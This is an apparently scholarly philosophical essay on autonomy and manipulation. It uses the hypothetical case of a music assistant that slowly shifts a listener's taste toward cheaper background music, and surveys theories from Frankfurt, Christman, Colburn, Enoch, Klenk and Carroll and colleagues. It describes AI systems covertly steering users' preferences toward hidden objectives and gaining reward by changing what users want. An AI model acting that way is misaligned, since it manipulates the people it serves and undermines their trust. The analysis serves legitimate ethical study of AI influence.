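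Marilyn Friedman raised the problem in 1986 that a higher-order preference can come from indoctrination as easily as any other preference. In her example, a woman's family has raised her to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order preference not to have such disobedient preferences. On an endorsement theory, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her dislike of the dishes. Friedman thought it more plausible that the dislike is the part of her that her upbringing did not shape.

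One could require a third-order preference that endorses the second-order one, but the same question would arise about the third. Frankfurt thought a person can stop the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. He also wrote, in 1975, that how she came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether she acts freely. This position is consistent, and it is practical because nobody has to reconstruct the history of a taste. But anyone who holds it has no autonomy-based complaint against an assistant that shapes which desires its users endorse, by whatever means.

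Dworkin did not go that far. He required "procedural independence", meaning that the influences on a person's reflection must not subvert it, as hypnosis and subliminal suggestion do. He admitted that he had no general account of which influences subvert reflection.

### History

John Christman tries to supply one by looking at how the preference developed. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, lists the four conditions that Christman set out in 1993. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

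1. she did not resist its development while she was aware of it, or would not have resisted if she had been aware;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that limits self-reflection;
3. her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception;
4. she is minimally rational about the desire at the time in question, with no manifest conflicts of desire that significantly affect what she does.

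Whether Mara meets the first condition depends on whether the change in her taste is judged as a whole or week by week. In January she would have objected, at least mildly, to the whole change, but the assistant made it a few songs at a time. By June she already half liked the smoother tracks, so if someone had told her about that week's adjustment, she might have accepted it, and she might have done the same in nearly every other week. Christman's condition concerns the development of the desire, which suggests judging the whole change, and on that reading Mara's taste fails. If each step is judged separately, a company could get her taste to pass by asking for her consent to each one.

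The second condition deals with some cases of manufactured endorsement. Mara's lack of resistance does not count if it happened because the assistant kept her too distracted to think. It is less clear how to treat the remarks on homework after work, because they gave her a reason of sorts and she found it convincing.

Christman revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). The person now imagines reflecting on the trait in light of how she came to have it. The trait is hers if she would not feel alienated from it, meaning unable to accept it as part of her life story. The December Mara passes, because when she learns everything she says that the assistant saved her the trouble of choosing. The two versions give different results here because the earlier one can be put to the January Mara, while the later one is put to the person who already has the trait. Christman requires that nothing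 distort the imagined reflection. But if the assistant helped to form the outlook from which Mara reflects, someone must still decide whether it distorted her thinking or merely changed her mind.

Alfred Mele's theory, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), depends less on what the person would say. In his example, Ann is a driven philosopher who developed her values herself. Her colleague Beth is just as able but more relaxed, until their dean has brainwashers secretly implant Ann's values in her. Beth examines her new devotion to work and endorses it wholeheartedly. Under an endorsement theory, the two women are now equally autonomous in this respect, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. Roughly, he holds that a person is not autonomous with respect to a value if it came from a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she did not arrange this herself, and she is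 practically unable to shed the value. He makes an exception if she has other values, not implanted in the same way, that would support it.

Mara differs from Beth in at least two ways. She heard every track, and her skips helped determine what came next, so the assistant did not bypass her responses. At most, it bypassed her judgment about where her listening was heading, which she never had occasion to use. She may also be able to shed the taste. If a fortnight with her old records would bring back her love of jazz, Mele's theory does not count against the new taste. If she has lost the ability to enjoy jazz over the year, she is closer to Beth. Resetting her recommender would therefore give evidence about her autonomy as well as about how lasting the change was.

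### Adaptive preferences and covert influence

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examined preferences that people form without noticing why. Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone has it because she believes other options are unavailable, rather than because of the merits of what is left, as when the fox calls the grapes he can't reach sour. He thought such preferences lack autonomy, but he could not find a satisfactory definition of autonomy and treated it as whatever remains after removing the desires shaped by irrational processes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because explaining why adaptation threatens autonomy requires some idea of what autonomy is.

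Elster also wanted to exempt "character planning", in which people deliberately fit their wants to their circumstances. Someone who cannot afford to travel might set out to become fond of walks near home. Colburn finds three ways in Elster's work to distinguish character planning from adaptive preference formation, and rejects each one.

- Adaptation is causal, while planning is conscious engineering. But planning has causes too, unless people who plan are somehow exempt from causation.
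- Adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But people become hungry and sleepy without meaning to, and these desires do not threaten their autonomy.
- Drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. But the wife in Friedman's example could unconsciously suppress her dislike of the dishes because of a higher-order wish to be obedient, and that looks like adaptation.

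Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement and independence. Endorsement need only be a disposition, so a talented pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing the two careers meets this condition if she would judge the research valuable on reflection. Independence requires that her reflection be free of anything that would make the decision less her own. Colburn argues that covert influence always destroys independence.

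Influence is often called covert if it works only, or works better, when the person is unaware of it. Colburn's definition is narrower. An explanation of someone's preference is covert if:

(a) a set of true propositions, together with general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the preference;

(b) she does not believe all of those propositions;

(c) it could not be the case that (a) holds and she believes them all.

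The explanation must therefore be one that she could not know while it remained the explanation, not just one she happens to be unaware of. Colburn's main example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The story comes from a marketing researcher who later admitted to faking the experiment, but it is still useful as an imaginary case. A viewer comes out wanting ice cream and thinks she wants it because ice cream is good. If she learns about the advertisements, she may lose the desire. She may keep it for reasons of her own, in which case the advertisements no longer explain it. Or she may keep it against her will, as an unwanted craving. In none of these cases does she sincerely hold the preference because of the advertisements while knowing about them. The fox is similar, because he could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that his only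 ground was the height of the vine. Character planning is different because the planner knows what she is doing.

Suppose that someone tells Mara in December exactly how her taste changed, and she goes on enjoying background music as before. Months of hearing smoother tracks explain her taste, and this remains true even when she believes it. Condition (c) is not met, so her taste is authentic by Colburn's definition. The girl who came to love olives at her grandmother's table also knows why she loves them. Tastes often survive this kind of knowledge because they did not rest on a reason that it could undermine.

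Colburn could answer that if the taste survives, its explanation must have changed, as with the viewer who finds her own reasons for wanting ice cream. That answer is less convincing for Mara, who has found no new reason and likes the music because of the same months of listening. A critic could also point out that her ignorance was part of the cause, since she might have told the assistant to stop if she had known in the spring. But in December she can believe that she was ignorant in the spring. To cover her case, Colburn would have to ask whether she could have known the explanation while the taste was forming. Her taste would then fail if knowing would have led her to stop the drift, a test close to Christman's first condition.

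One advantage of Colburn's definition is that researchers can partly test for covertness by telling people what shaped a preference and seeing whether they still hold it. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book kept it again after learning how the chatbot had steered them. The explanation for their preference was probably not covert in Colburn's sense, although many may have cared too little about the book to reconsider.

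It is harder to show that covertness is a defect. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that Colburn's argument fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Someone with a covertly formed preference is ignorant about herself, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the preference is defective. Colburn gives one in a 2015 chapter. He argues that people's own perspectives have a certain authority over what makes their lives go well, and that these perspectives lose that authority when people's account of a preference has nothing to do with the real explanation. This is persuasive for a hypnotized cult member who says she gives away her money because Zeus is great. It is less persuasive for tastes, because people who just like something are not offering an explanation that could be wrong.

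Colburn also uses "authentic" to mean that satisfying the preference helps a person's life go well. On that view, satisfying a covertly formed taste for ice cream adds nothing to the viewer's welfare, even if she enjoys the ice cream. Those who find that hard to accept can keep his account of covert influence and reject the link to welfare.

### Relations with other people

In the theories so far, autonomy depends on a person's states of mind and how they arose. In relational theories, it also depends on her position among other people. Weaker versions hold that people need relationships to develop and exercise the capacities for autonomy, while stronger versions hold that certain relationships are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that someone who lives contentedly under another person's control is not autonomous, even if she chose the arrangement and still endorses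 it. Andrea Westlund's theory depends more on the person's own attitude, since it requires her to be ready to answer for her commitments when other people question them.

Mara probably passes Westlund's test. If a friend asks what happened to the jazz, the question may surprise her, but she can reply that the new music is pleasant and easy to work to. On Oshana's approach, we would ask how much power the company has over her. The assistant does not control her life if it only chooses songs and she can open the catalogue whenever she likes. If it also selected her news, managed her money and arranged when she saw her friends, the company would have much more power over her, even if she were as satisfied with each service as she is with the music.

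*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, calls one version of this "substitution", in which a system takes over functions that used to belong to the user over long use. A user who has gradually outsourced her judgment may be entirely satisfied, so the framework rightly does not treat surface consent as evidence of autonomy. But contented delegation isn't evidence of lost autonomy either, since people often let a waiter choose their wine without losing control of their lives.

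Dependence on others can also increase autonomy. A blog post from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, applies Joel Anderson's "scaffolding" approach to medical patients. Talking a decision through with clinicians or relatives can help a patient understand her values and consider alternatives, which extends her autonomy as long as she still feels the decision is her own. An assistant could do the same for Mara by pointing out that she has been skipping the long solos and asking whether she wants something easier. But an assistant that influences Mara's decision may also influence whether it feels like her own, so this condition has the same weakness as endorsement.

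### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Some of the disagreement about Mara may arise because people use "autonomy" to mean two things. David Enoch distinguishes autonomy as non-alienation from autonomy as sovereignty. A person has non-alienation to the extent that her life fits her own deep commitments, and sovereignty to the extent that she has the last word on matters that are hers to decide. The two usually go together, since people who run their own lives tend to run them by their own values, but a person can have one without the other.

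| | The taste fits the person's deeper commitments | The taste conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| She decided on the change | Mara asks in January for music she can work to | A woman takes up smoking on her own initiative and now hates the craving |
| Someone else decided on it | Mara's assistant makes the change without asking | A viewer rejects the craving that a hidden advertisement gave her |

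Enoch uses the distinction to explain why it sometimes matters that a person would have consented to something, even though she did not. If an unconscious patient would have agreed to a transfusion, the treatment does not conflict with her values. Her hypothetical consent is therefore relevant to non-alienation, but it does not mean that she made the decision. Similarly, the approval that Mara would give on reflection is good evidence that she is not alienated from her taste, but it cannot show that she exercised any sovereignty over the change.

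So the complaint on Mara's behalf has to be about sovereignty, and a critic must explain why her sovereignty covers her tastes. People normally claim the last word over decisions, such as whom to marry or whether to have an operation. They have no veto over which music they come to like from hearing it in a café near the office. But the café does not work for them. Mara's assistant works for her, and it changed what she wants to hear when she had only asked it to choose music. One can object to this much as one would object to an employee who goes beyond his instructions, even if the results are good. The objection depends on what she asked for, so it would be weaker against a radio station that had the same effect on her.

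In a 2020 article on adaptive preferences, Enoch argues, roughly, that such preferences lack autonomy when injustice helped cause them. This explains why it is worse for women to lower their ambitions because employers discriminate than for a short man to give up on professional basketball. The account does not help much with Mara, because a critic would have to show that the company treated her unjustly before concluding that her taste lacks autonomy.

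*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the sense of being free. This distinction may sound like Enoch's but is different. Mara seems to have had both kinds of autonomy all year, because she could play anything she wanted and felt free to do so. Neither concept captures the complaint about her case, which concerns what made her want one thing rather than another.

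### Whether ordinary tastes would pass

A skeptic can object that every preference has causes its owner did not choose. Mara's original love of jazz might have come from her father's records, a good teacher and the town where she grew up. If unchosen causes rule out autonomy, that taste was never hers either, and if they don't, the assistant is just the latest influence on her taste.

This is a good argument against two simple theories. Colburn rejects the idea that authentic preferences have no external cause, because then no preference would be authentic unless determinism is false. He also rejects the idea that they can't be caused by another person. If a friend lends him a CD to get him hooked on Handel and it works, his enjoyment of Handel still makes his life better, whereas an addiction he acquired on his own may not. But none of the theories above requires a preference to be uncaused.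 On those theories, autonomy depends on whether the person would have resisted, whether the process bypassed her capacities, whether she could have known about it, or who was in control. These conditions affect whether she can do anything about the influence, which is a reason to care about them even if everything has a cause.

Childhood raises a harder version of the objection. Parents shape a child's tastes before she can reflect on anything, and most people count those tastes as hers if she accepts them as an adult. By the same reasoning, Mara's approval in December should make her tastes her own. One answer is that Mara and Beth each had a settled outlook from which to object, and a small child does not. If that is right, autonomy gives some protection to whatever outlook a person already has, including its accidental parts. Many people will find this reasonable, but it also means that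 autonomy would have limited the assistant less if the user had never formed any taste in music.

Another objection is that a demanding standard would disqualify most of what people like. Colburn imagines waking up with a desire to climb Ben Nevis and not knowing where it came from. Perhaps he saw a photograph or read something about Everest. There may be nothing wrong with this desire, so a theory that required people to be conscious of forming their preferences would exclude far too much. He therefore requires only that the explanation for a preference not be necessarily hidden from the person who has it.

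Even that standard may disqualify many preferences. Colburn draws on an argument by the philosopher Roger Crisp, who imagined a buyer of "Pongo Peach" cosmetics. She thinks she buys them to look good, but the advertising has in fact linked them to her unconscious desire for adventure. The advertising would not work if it openly told adventurous people to use the brand. Crisp believes much advertising is like this, which would make inauthentic preferences very common, and Colburn accepts that they may be. If so, someone who wants to limit AI assistants needs a reason beyond the fact that they produce inauthentic preferences, because ordinary advertising produces them too.

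The usual reply is that autonomy comes in degrees. A preference can be more or less a person's own, depending on how easily she could have noticed the influence, whether she could compare the alternatives, and how hard it would be to go back. On this view, Mara's taste is less autonomous than if she had found the music herself, but more autonomous than Beth's devotion to work. This fits most people's reactions better than a yes-or-no verdict. It also allows a critic to argue that an assistant that adjusts to one listener every day reduces her autonomy more than a billboard does. But a legislator has to decide how much loss of autonomy to permit, and the theories do not supply a threshold. They also provide no way to combine the factors when, for example, a change was very hard to notice but would be easy to undo.

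One can also apply the demanding standard only to the commitments around which people organize their lives, such as their religion, politics, work and closest relationships. Most minor tastes, such as a preference for one breakfast cereal over another, would not have to meet it. On this approach, Mara's loss of autonomy is real but minor, unless jazz was central to who she was. If she were a saxophonist who had stopped practicing because of the change, the same drift would matter far more. The approach also explains why people's intuitions about her case are weak. Little depends on what she listens to, which makes it easy to suppose that she is no worse off and also means that less of her autonomy is at stake.

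### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people who use AI to help them make decisions may undergo "inauthentic value shifts". They judge authenticity by a person's practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world, deliberates and acts. To judge whether a new value fits that identity, she must in principle be able to become aware that her values have changed. If small changes build up without her awareness, she may end up with values she would not accept as her own. Buijsman and colleagues consider this worse than losing a skill, which practice can restore, because it is harder to detect and because her new values may hinder attempts to recover the old ones.

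Buijsman and colleagues draw some of their evidence from a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. The participants made more errors of the kind the system made, and kept making them in a second task after the researchers took the system away. Buijsman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with writing assistants biased toward one opinion. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the assistant's bias when they agreed with it, and 30 percent when they disagreed.

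These results show that people can absorb a bias without noticing, but they concern classification errors and opinions about social media, not people's central commitments. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that such shifts accumulate into a change of values. Later evidence on values is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models shifts people's priorities toward personal concerns, but only temporarily. It cites another study whose title refers to "lasting changes in human moral values" after brief conversations with chatbots.

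The evidence that Buijsman and colleagues offer also does not establish that their condition is violated. The condition is that a person could become aware of the shift. Most people in the writing experiment did not notice it, but they might have been able to if someone had told them. Mara could have found out by scrolling through a year of listening history, so she seems to meet the condition as stated. A stricter condition that required actual awareness would exclude her preference, but it would also exclude the desire to climb Ben Nevis.

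Practical identity may not be a stable standard either. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), sustained use of a chatbot can make a person's self-image more like the chatbot's personality without her noticing. If so, someone who checks a new value against her sense of who she is may be using a standard that the chatbot has already altered, which is the same problem that endorsement has. Sharma and colleagues faced a related difficulty when studying real conversations. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a user's real values were, so they had their classifier look for signs such as the user adopting a confident moral evaluation uncritically.

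*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarizes two objections from a 2025 commentary by Aboodi. The first is that a shift in values may be a problem if manipulation caused it, but inauthenticity is not an independent problem. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is itself peculiar to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures. Aboodi aimed the second objection at the original article's claim that people from other cultures are at special risk because chatbots tend to express American values.

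In their reply, subtitled "More than Manipulation", Buijsman and colleagues argue that alienation from one's own identity is a problem designers need to take into account. They also cite evidence that language models align closely with American cultural values. Suppose a woman in Jakarta consults a chatbot about family matters for several years and slowly comes to give her own career more weight than her parents' wishes. Nobody intended this, and the chatbot only reflected the text it learned from. If Aboodi is right, there is nothing further to object to, and we could compare her to someone who moves to California and picks up local attitudes. Buijsman and colleagues can say that she has lost something if her new priorities conflict with who she is and she never had a chance to notice the conflict. That seems right, and a designer who can foresee such a loss has a reason to prevent it even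 if nobody has wronged her. But the reason applies only if there is a conflict. If she looks back on the change and is content with it, their theory gives little ground for complaint.

The objection about culture is weaker as it stands. An ideal can be sound no matter where it first became popular, and someone who cares more about tradition than about autonomy could still object to a chatbot that gradually drew her away from her tradition. She might call the loss disloyalty rather than inauthenticity. Still, the objection is a useful warning against treating independence from one's family as the mark of an authentic choice.

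Aboodi's first objection matters more for Mara. Her new taste does not conflict with her other commitments, and she approves of it when she learns how it formed, so she is not alienated in the sense that concerns Buijsman and colleagues. If the company did not manipulate her either, the remaining complaint is that it changed her taste without giving her a say.

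## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence on beliefs and tastes

If the company manipulated Mara, it wronged her in a familiar way, even though she likes the result. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that people usually think wrongs its target, but philosophers disagree about which influences count as manipulation. Their standard examples involve schemers such as Iago, who talks Othello into murderous jealousy, and a program that picks songs has little in common with him. Most theories of manipulation also concern beliefs and decisions, so applying them to a taste that changed over a year takes some work.

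### Four definitions of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open, since a person who hears an argument or a threat normally knows what the other party wants. Manipulators can lie, as when a man pretends that his mother is coming to visit so that his partner will clean the house. They can also use temptation, guilt or a common bias such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

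This definition fits much of what people dislike about targeted advertising, but some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice books a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, although his tactic is obvious. In Klenk's own example, Zaire works in online marketing and sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

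Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that has failed, and note that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. This answers the case of a customer who sees through a car salesman's flattery, but not that of Janice and Zaire, who knew about the influence and were moved by it anyway. Klenk also objects that if discovery ends manipulation, then whether a person manipulates depends on how alert the target is, and it becomes tempting to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. This is a little unfair to Susser and colleagues, who treat the attempt to hide an influence as the central feature, so that a person who tries and fails is still behaving manipulatively.

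The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he defined it as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and fear falls short if there is nothing to be afraid of. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker thinks it false. The definition fits Iago very well, but it is harder to apply to Janice's father. He sincerely thinks that she ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he is not giving her a faulty emotion.

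Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adds the case of Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Her alarm is appropriate, and he has not misled her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle revised his theory in 2025 to cover pressure as well as trickery. In the new version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. But Carola may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than having an injured husband. She would then be making no mistake, yet Mark would still seem to be manipulating her.

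Klenk argues that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it will show that person any reasons to do so. Mark would have used his threat whether or not the lunch was worth eating. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he renamed it indifference, because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy rather than a careful schemer. The definition also covers a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that will win their votes. This is less clearly manipulation, since the voters got sound reasons and could assess them.

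The main problem with Klenk's definition is that it covers too much. A father who sings to get his toddler into the bath is not trying to show her why she should bathe. A man who wears a good suit to an interview wants to look reliable, and he may not care whether a suit is evidence of reliability. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and says that this is often permissible, because he does not define manipulation as bad. His position is consistent, but it means that classifying an influence as manipulation does not settle whether anyone did anything wrong.

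Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of his book *Manipulation*, proposes that manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice". He does not think any single definition covers every case, and he allows that a manipulative act can be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health. His test cases include the frightening pictures that some governments require on cigarette packets. These work on fear more than on reflection, but many people would hesitate to call them manipulative, because smoking really is frightening. Shouting "Duck!" does not engage deliberation either. Sunstein could reply that neither influence is disrespectful, but then we need to know what respect requires, and people who disagree about manipulation are likely to disagree about that too.

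Mara's assistant is a borderline case under most of these definitions. She did not notice its influence but could have by scrolling through her listening history, so it may not have been covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. It is also debatable whether liking easy music after a day's work is an exploitable weakness. Under Noggle's original definition, the answer depends partly on what the company's staff think of background music. If they consider it as good as jazz, they have not tried to give her a taste that falls short of any ideal, but if they privately think it is rubbish, the same playlists may be manipulative. Klenk's definition probably does cover the company, because it would have used the same method whether or not that method gave her any reason to prefer the new music. None of the four definitions requires manipulation to leave its target worse off, so the company may have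 manipulated Mara even though she is satisfied.

Manipulation also doesn't always reduce autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided, after much thought, to leave an abusive partner, and a friend plays on her emotions to stop her from going back. The friend has manipulated her, but in support of her own decision. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that showing that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy requires empirical testing. The label "manipulation" therefore only partly explains what is wrong with an influence, and a critic of Mara's assistant has to say which feature of its influence was objectionable and why. Barnhill recommends this approach for practical ethics in general.

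### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A recommender that ranks songs by how likely a listener is to finish them has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its designers may never have thought about changing anyone's taste. If manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear whether anyone manipulated Mara.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to respond. One is to drop the requirement of intention, at the risk of counting accidents as manipulation. Another is to keep it and conclude that software does not manipulate, which would let companies avoid the charge of manipulation by automating. Some philosophers prefer to say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation. Others blame designers who did not take enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron's work on human manipulation gives this last option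 some support, since she argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by wanting to get his way and not caring how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) applies a similar idea to law. It proposes either attributing an intention to an AI system based on what its designers intended or what the product is for, or asking what harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, avoid questions about minds by analyzing manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. In Mara's case the relevant path would be:

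songs selected → Mara's taste → songs she finishes → reward

If training rewards the assistant for a whole year of listening, the assistant can earn more reward by changing her taste, because her taste affects that reward. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a notion of intent that does not involve consciousness. In their account, a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects its objective.

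One way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Engineers could run a copy of Mara's assistant in which jazz costs the company less than background music. If the copy moved similar listeners toward jazz, that would suggest the original drift was a way to save money. If it still moved them toward background music, the savings were probably a side effect of following their skips. Outsiders can seldom run such a test, because companies keep their recommenders secret and have little to gain if it shows that they manipulate people.

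The company's own conduct can matter even if the drift began by accident. By the summer, somebody in its finance department may have noticed that Mara and others like her had become cheaper to serve. If the company understands this effect and leaves the system running, it has chosen to go on influencing its users, and Baron's idea of recklessness, or something stronger, would apply.

On covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, they have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Janice fits neither category, because she did not welcome the pressure but was free to get on the plane. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, cites guilt trips as a reason to treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation rather than part of its definition.

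Harm is difficult to assess because someone has to choose a baseline. If we compare a music recommender's user with how she was at the start, every significant change is suspect, including what she learns from the news. Comparing her with how she would have been without the recommender seems better, but that depends on what she would have done instead. She might have used a rival service, listened to the radio or picked albums at random, and her taste might have developed differently in each case.

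Some researchers have proposed a simpler rule that classifies all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, even when it is harmless. Carroll and colleagues reject this rule because influence is often the whole purpose of a system. A program that chooses the order of a student's math exercises would be useless if it did not try to change what the student believes. People can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants her video recommendations to get her interested in mathematics.

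*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition suits assistants better because it does not require a humanlike state of mind. Mara knows that her assistant tries to play things she will listen to, but she does not know that cheaper songs are better for the company. If the system was working toward lower costs, its objective was hidden from her and it manipulated her in this sense. If it only responded to her skips, the case for calling it manipulation is much weaker, though the company is still responsible for what it did once it knew.

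### A test for influence on beliefs

For beliefs, there is a reasonably good way to tell persuasion from manipulation, because beliefs can be judged against evidence. A persuader should be accurate and open to reply.

Accuracy has to cover what a speaker implies as well as what he says. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells her about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but dwelling on them suggests that flying is more dangerous than it is. In the conspiracy experiments, a model restricted to accurate claims could still promote false theories by leaving out context. Omission can be wrong even if the resulting belief is true. A doctor who rightly thinks a vaccine is safe might conceal a rare side effect so that her patient will agree. This wrongs the patient because the doctor has decided for him which evidence he is fit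 to see.

A persuader is open to reply if the other person can question the claims and a good answer would change what the persuader goes on to say. The second condition is easy to overlook with chatbots because they will discuss an objection for as long as the user likes. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot's instructions were to argue against whatever the user believed. It could respond to each point she made, but nothing she said could have made it agree with her, and it would have argued the opposite case to a neighbor who disagreed with her.

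Advocates behave like this too. A defense lawyer does not switch sides after a strong speech by the prosecutor, but we do not normally accuse her of manipulating the jury, because the jurors know her role and can discount what she says. The participants who had the single open conversation were in a similar position to the jurors, but those in the hidden-persuasion group had no such warning. So a partisan persuader can be legitimate if people know that it is partisan and can hear the other side. These conditions are harder to meet for an assistant that people consult about everything than for a lawyer.

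Appeals to emotion can pass the test. Asking a bully to imagine being bullied appeals to his feelings, but through them he can learn something true about what he is doing. The test is less reliable when one party knows much more than the other. A user who can always reply but lacks the relevant facts may lose every argument to a well-informed chatbot, even when the chatbot is wrong. She then depends on the chatbot being accurate, and someone else has to check that it is.

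### Why tastes need a different test

The record of Mara's year with the assistant might not contain one false statement. Tastes often change through exposure and habit, with no argument to assess. People do give reasons for liking music, but these reasons work differently from evidence. If a friend tells Mara to "listen to what the drummer is doing under the solo", he draws her attention to part of the music without proving that the piece is good, and she finds out by listening whether she likes it. The closest equivalent to accuracy here is letting her experience the music for herself, which the assistant did with every track. It changed her taste by choosing which tracks she heard.

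Many influences affect beliefs and tastes together. An assistant may tell a listener that critics love an album, or that her friends have stopped playing another, and she may enjoy the music more or less as a result. The test for beliefs applies to those claims even though their purpose is to change what she likes. It also applies to most preferences for phone plans and insurance, because these depend almost entirely on what people believe about the options. Cases are harder to judge when the influence involves no claim that can be checked for truth.

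In "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives an account of autonomy in matters of taste. We want our judgments about art to be right, so deferring to experts would seem sensible, yet we expect people to judge for themselves. Nguyen explains this by comparing art appreciation to playing a game. Players try to win, but the value is often in playing. Similarly, people looking at a painting try to understand it correctly, but the value is mainly in looking and working it out. Someone who takes an expert's verdict on trust misses that activity, like someone who looks up the answers to a crossword.

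This helps explain what Mara may have lost. In January she worked to follow jazz solos until they made sense, but in December she was listening to music that required no such work. If that work made listening valuable, she lost that value when the assistant replaced one pleasure with another. But Nguyen's objection is to accepting a verdict on trust, which the assistant never asked her to do. His account also covers only appreciation, and people use music for many other things, such as getting through the ironing. His theory gives a reason to regret that Mara stopped engaging with difficult music, but it does not by itself show that the company wronged her.

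Nguyen's idea of value capture is closer to what recommenders do. Value capture happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simple, usually numerical versions of them, and the simple versions take over her thinking. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. Nguyen worries that such people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and adopt values that an institution designed for its own convenience.

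In Mara's story, the assistant uses a simple measure of how much she likes a song. She never sees the measure, but over the year her taste comes to fit it. This would be an ordinary case of value capture if her app instead displayed a count of songs finished without skipping and she began choosing music to raise it. Nguyen's worry about convenience still applies, because she now likes what the company finds easy to measure and cheap to supply. But his explanation that people are captured by the appeal of a clear score does not apply, because she did not adopt the measure as a goal.

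### A teacher, a friend, an advertiser and an assistant

We usually have no objection to people who change our tastes, and comparing them with Mara's assistant shows which differences matter.

| | Does she know her taste is a target? | What is the influence for? | What does it respond to? | How can she get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music teacher | Yes, it is part of the lesson | Helping her hear more | Her questions, boredom and progress | Change teachers or stop |
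| Friend with records | Usually | Sharing what he loves | Her reactions and what she says about them | Ask for something else |
| Advertiser | She knows it is selling, but perhaps not how | A sale | Sales figures | Ignore it, if she can |
| Mara's assistant | No | Keeping her listening at low cost | Her skips | Search the catalogue, once she notices |

A commercial aim matters mainly when it changes what the influencer does and the person influenced would not expect it to. If Mara learned that a record label had been paying her friend to play its bands, she would feel used, even though the records and her enjoyment of them would be the same, because the money had determined what her friend played. A piano teacher also works for money, but her fee does not determine which pieces she assigns, and nobody thinks it taints a student's love of Bach.

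Responsiveness is harder to assess. Mara's assistant adjusted to her every day, which in one sense made it the most responsive of the four, but it responded only to what she did and had no way to take in what she thought about it. A skip does not show whether she is bored with jazz or just tired and planning to return to the solo on Saturday. A good teacher who saw a student avoiding the hard pieces would ask why, and might then give her something easier or persuade her to persist. If the student said she wanted to be able to play Coltrane by the spring, the teacher would change the lessons.

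Ease of exit gives Mara some protection. She could choose anything in the catalogue all year, whereas leaving a teacher may require an awkward conversation. But an exit helps only someone who has a reason to look for it. Mara can easily resist her friend's influence because she can tell that he is playing her a lot of soul. Openness therefore matters more than ease of exit. It also matters for responsiveness, since people cannot object to a change they do not know about.

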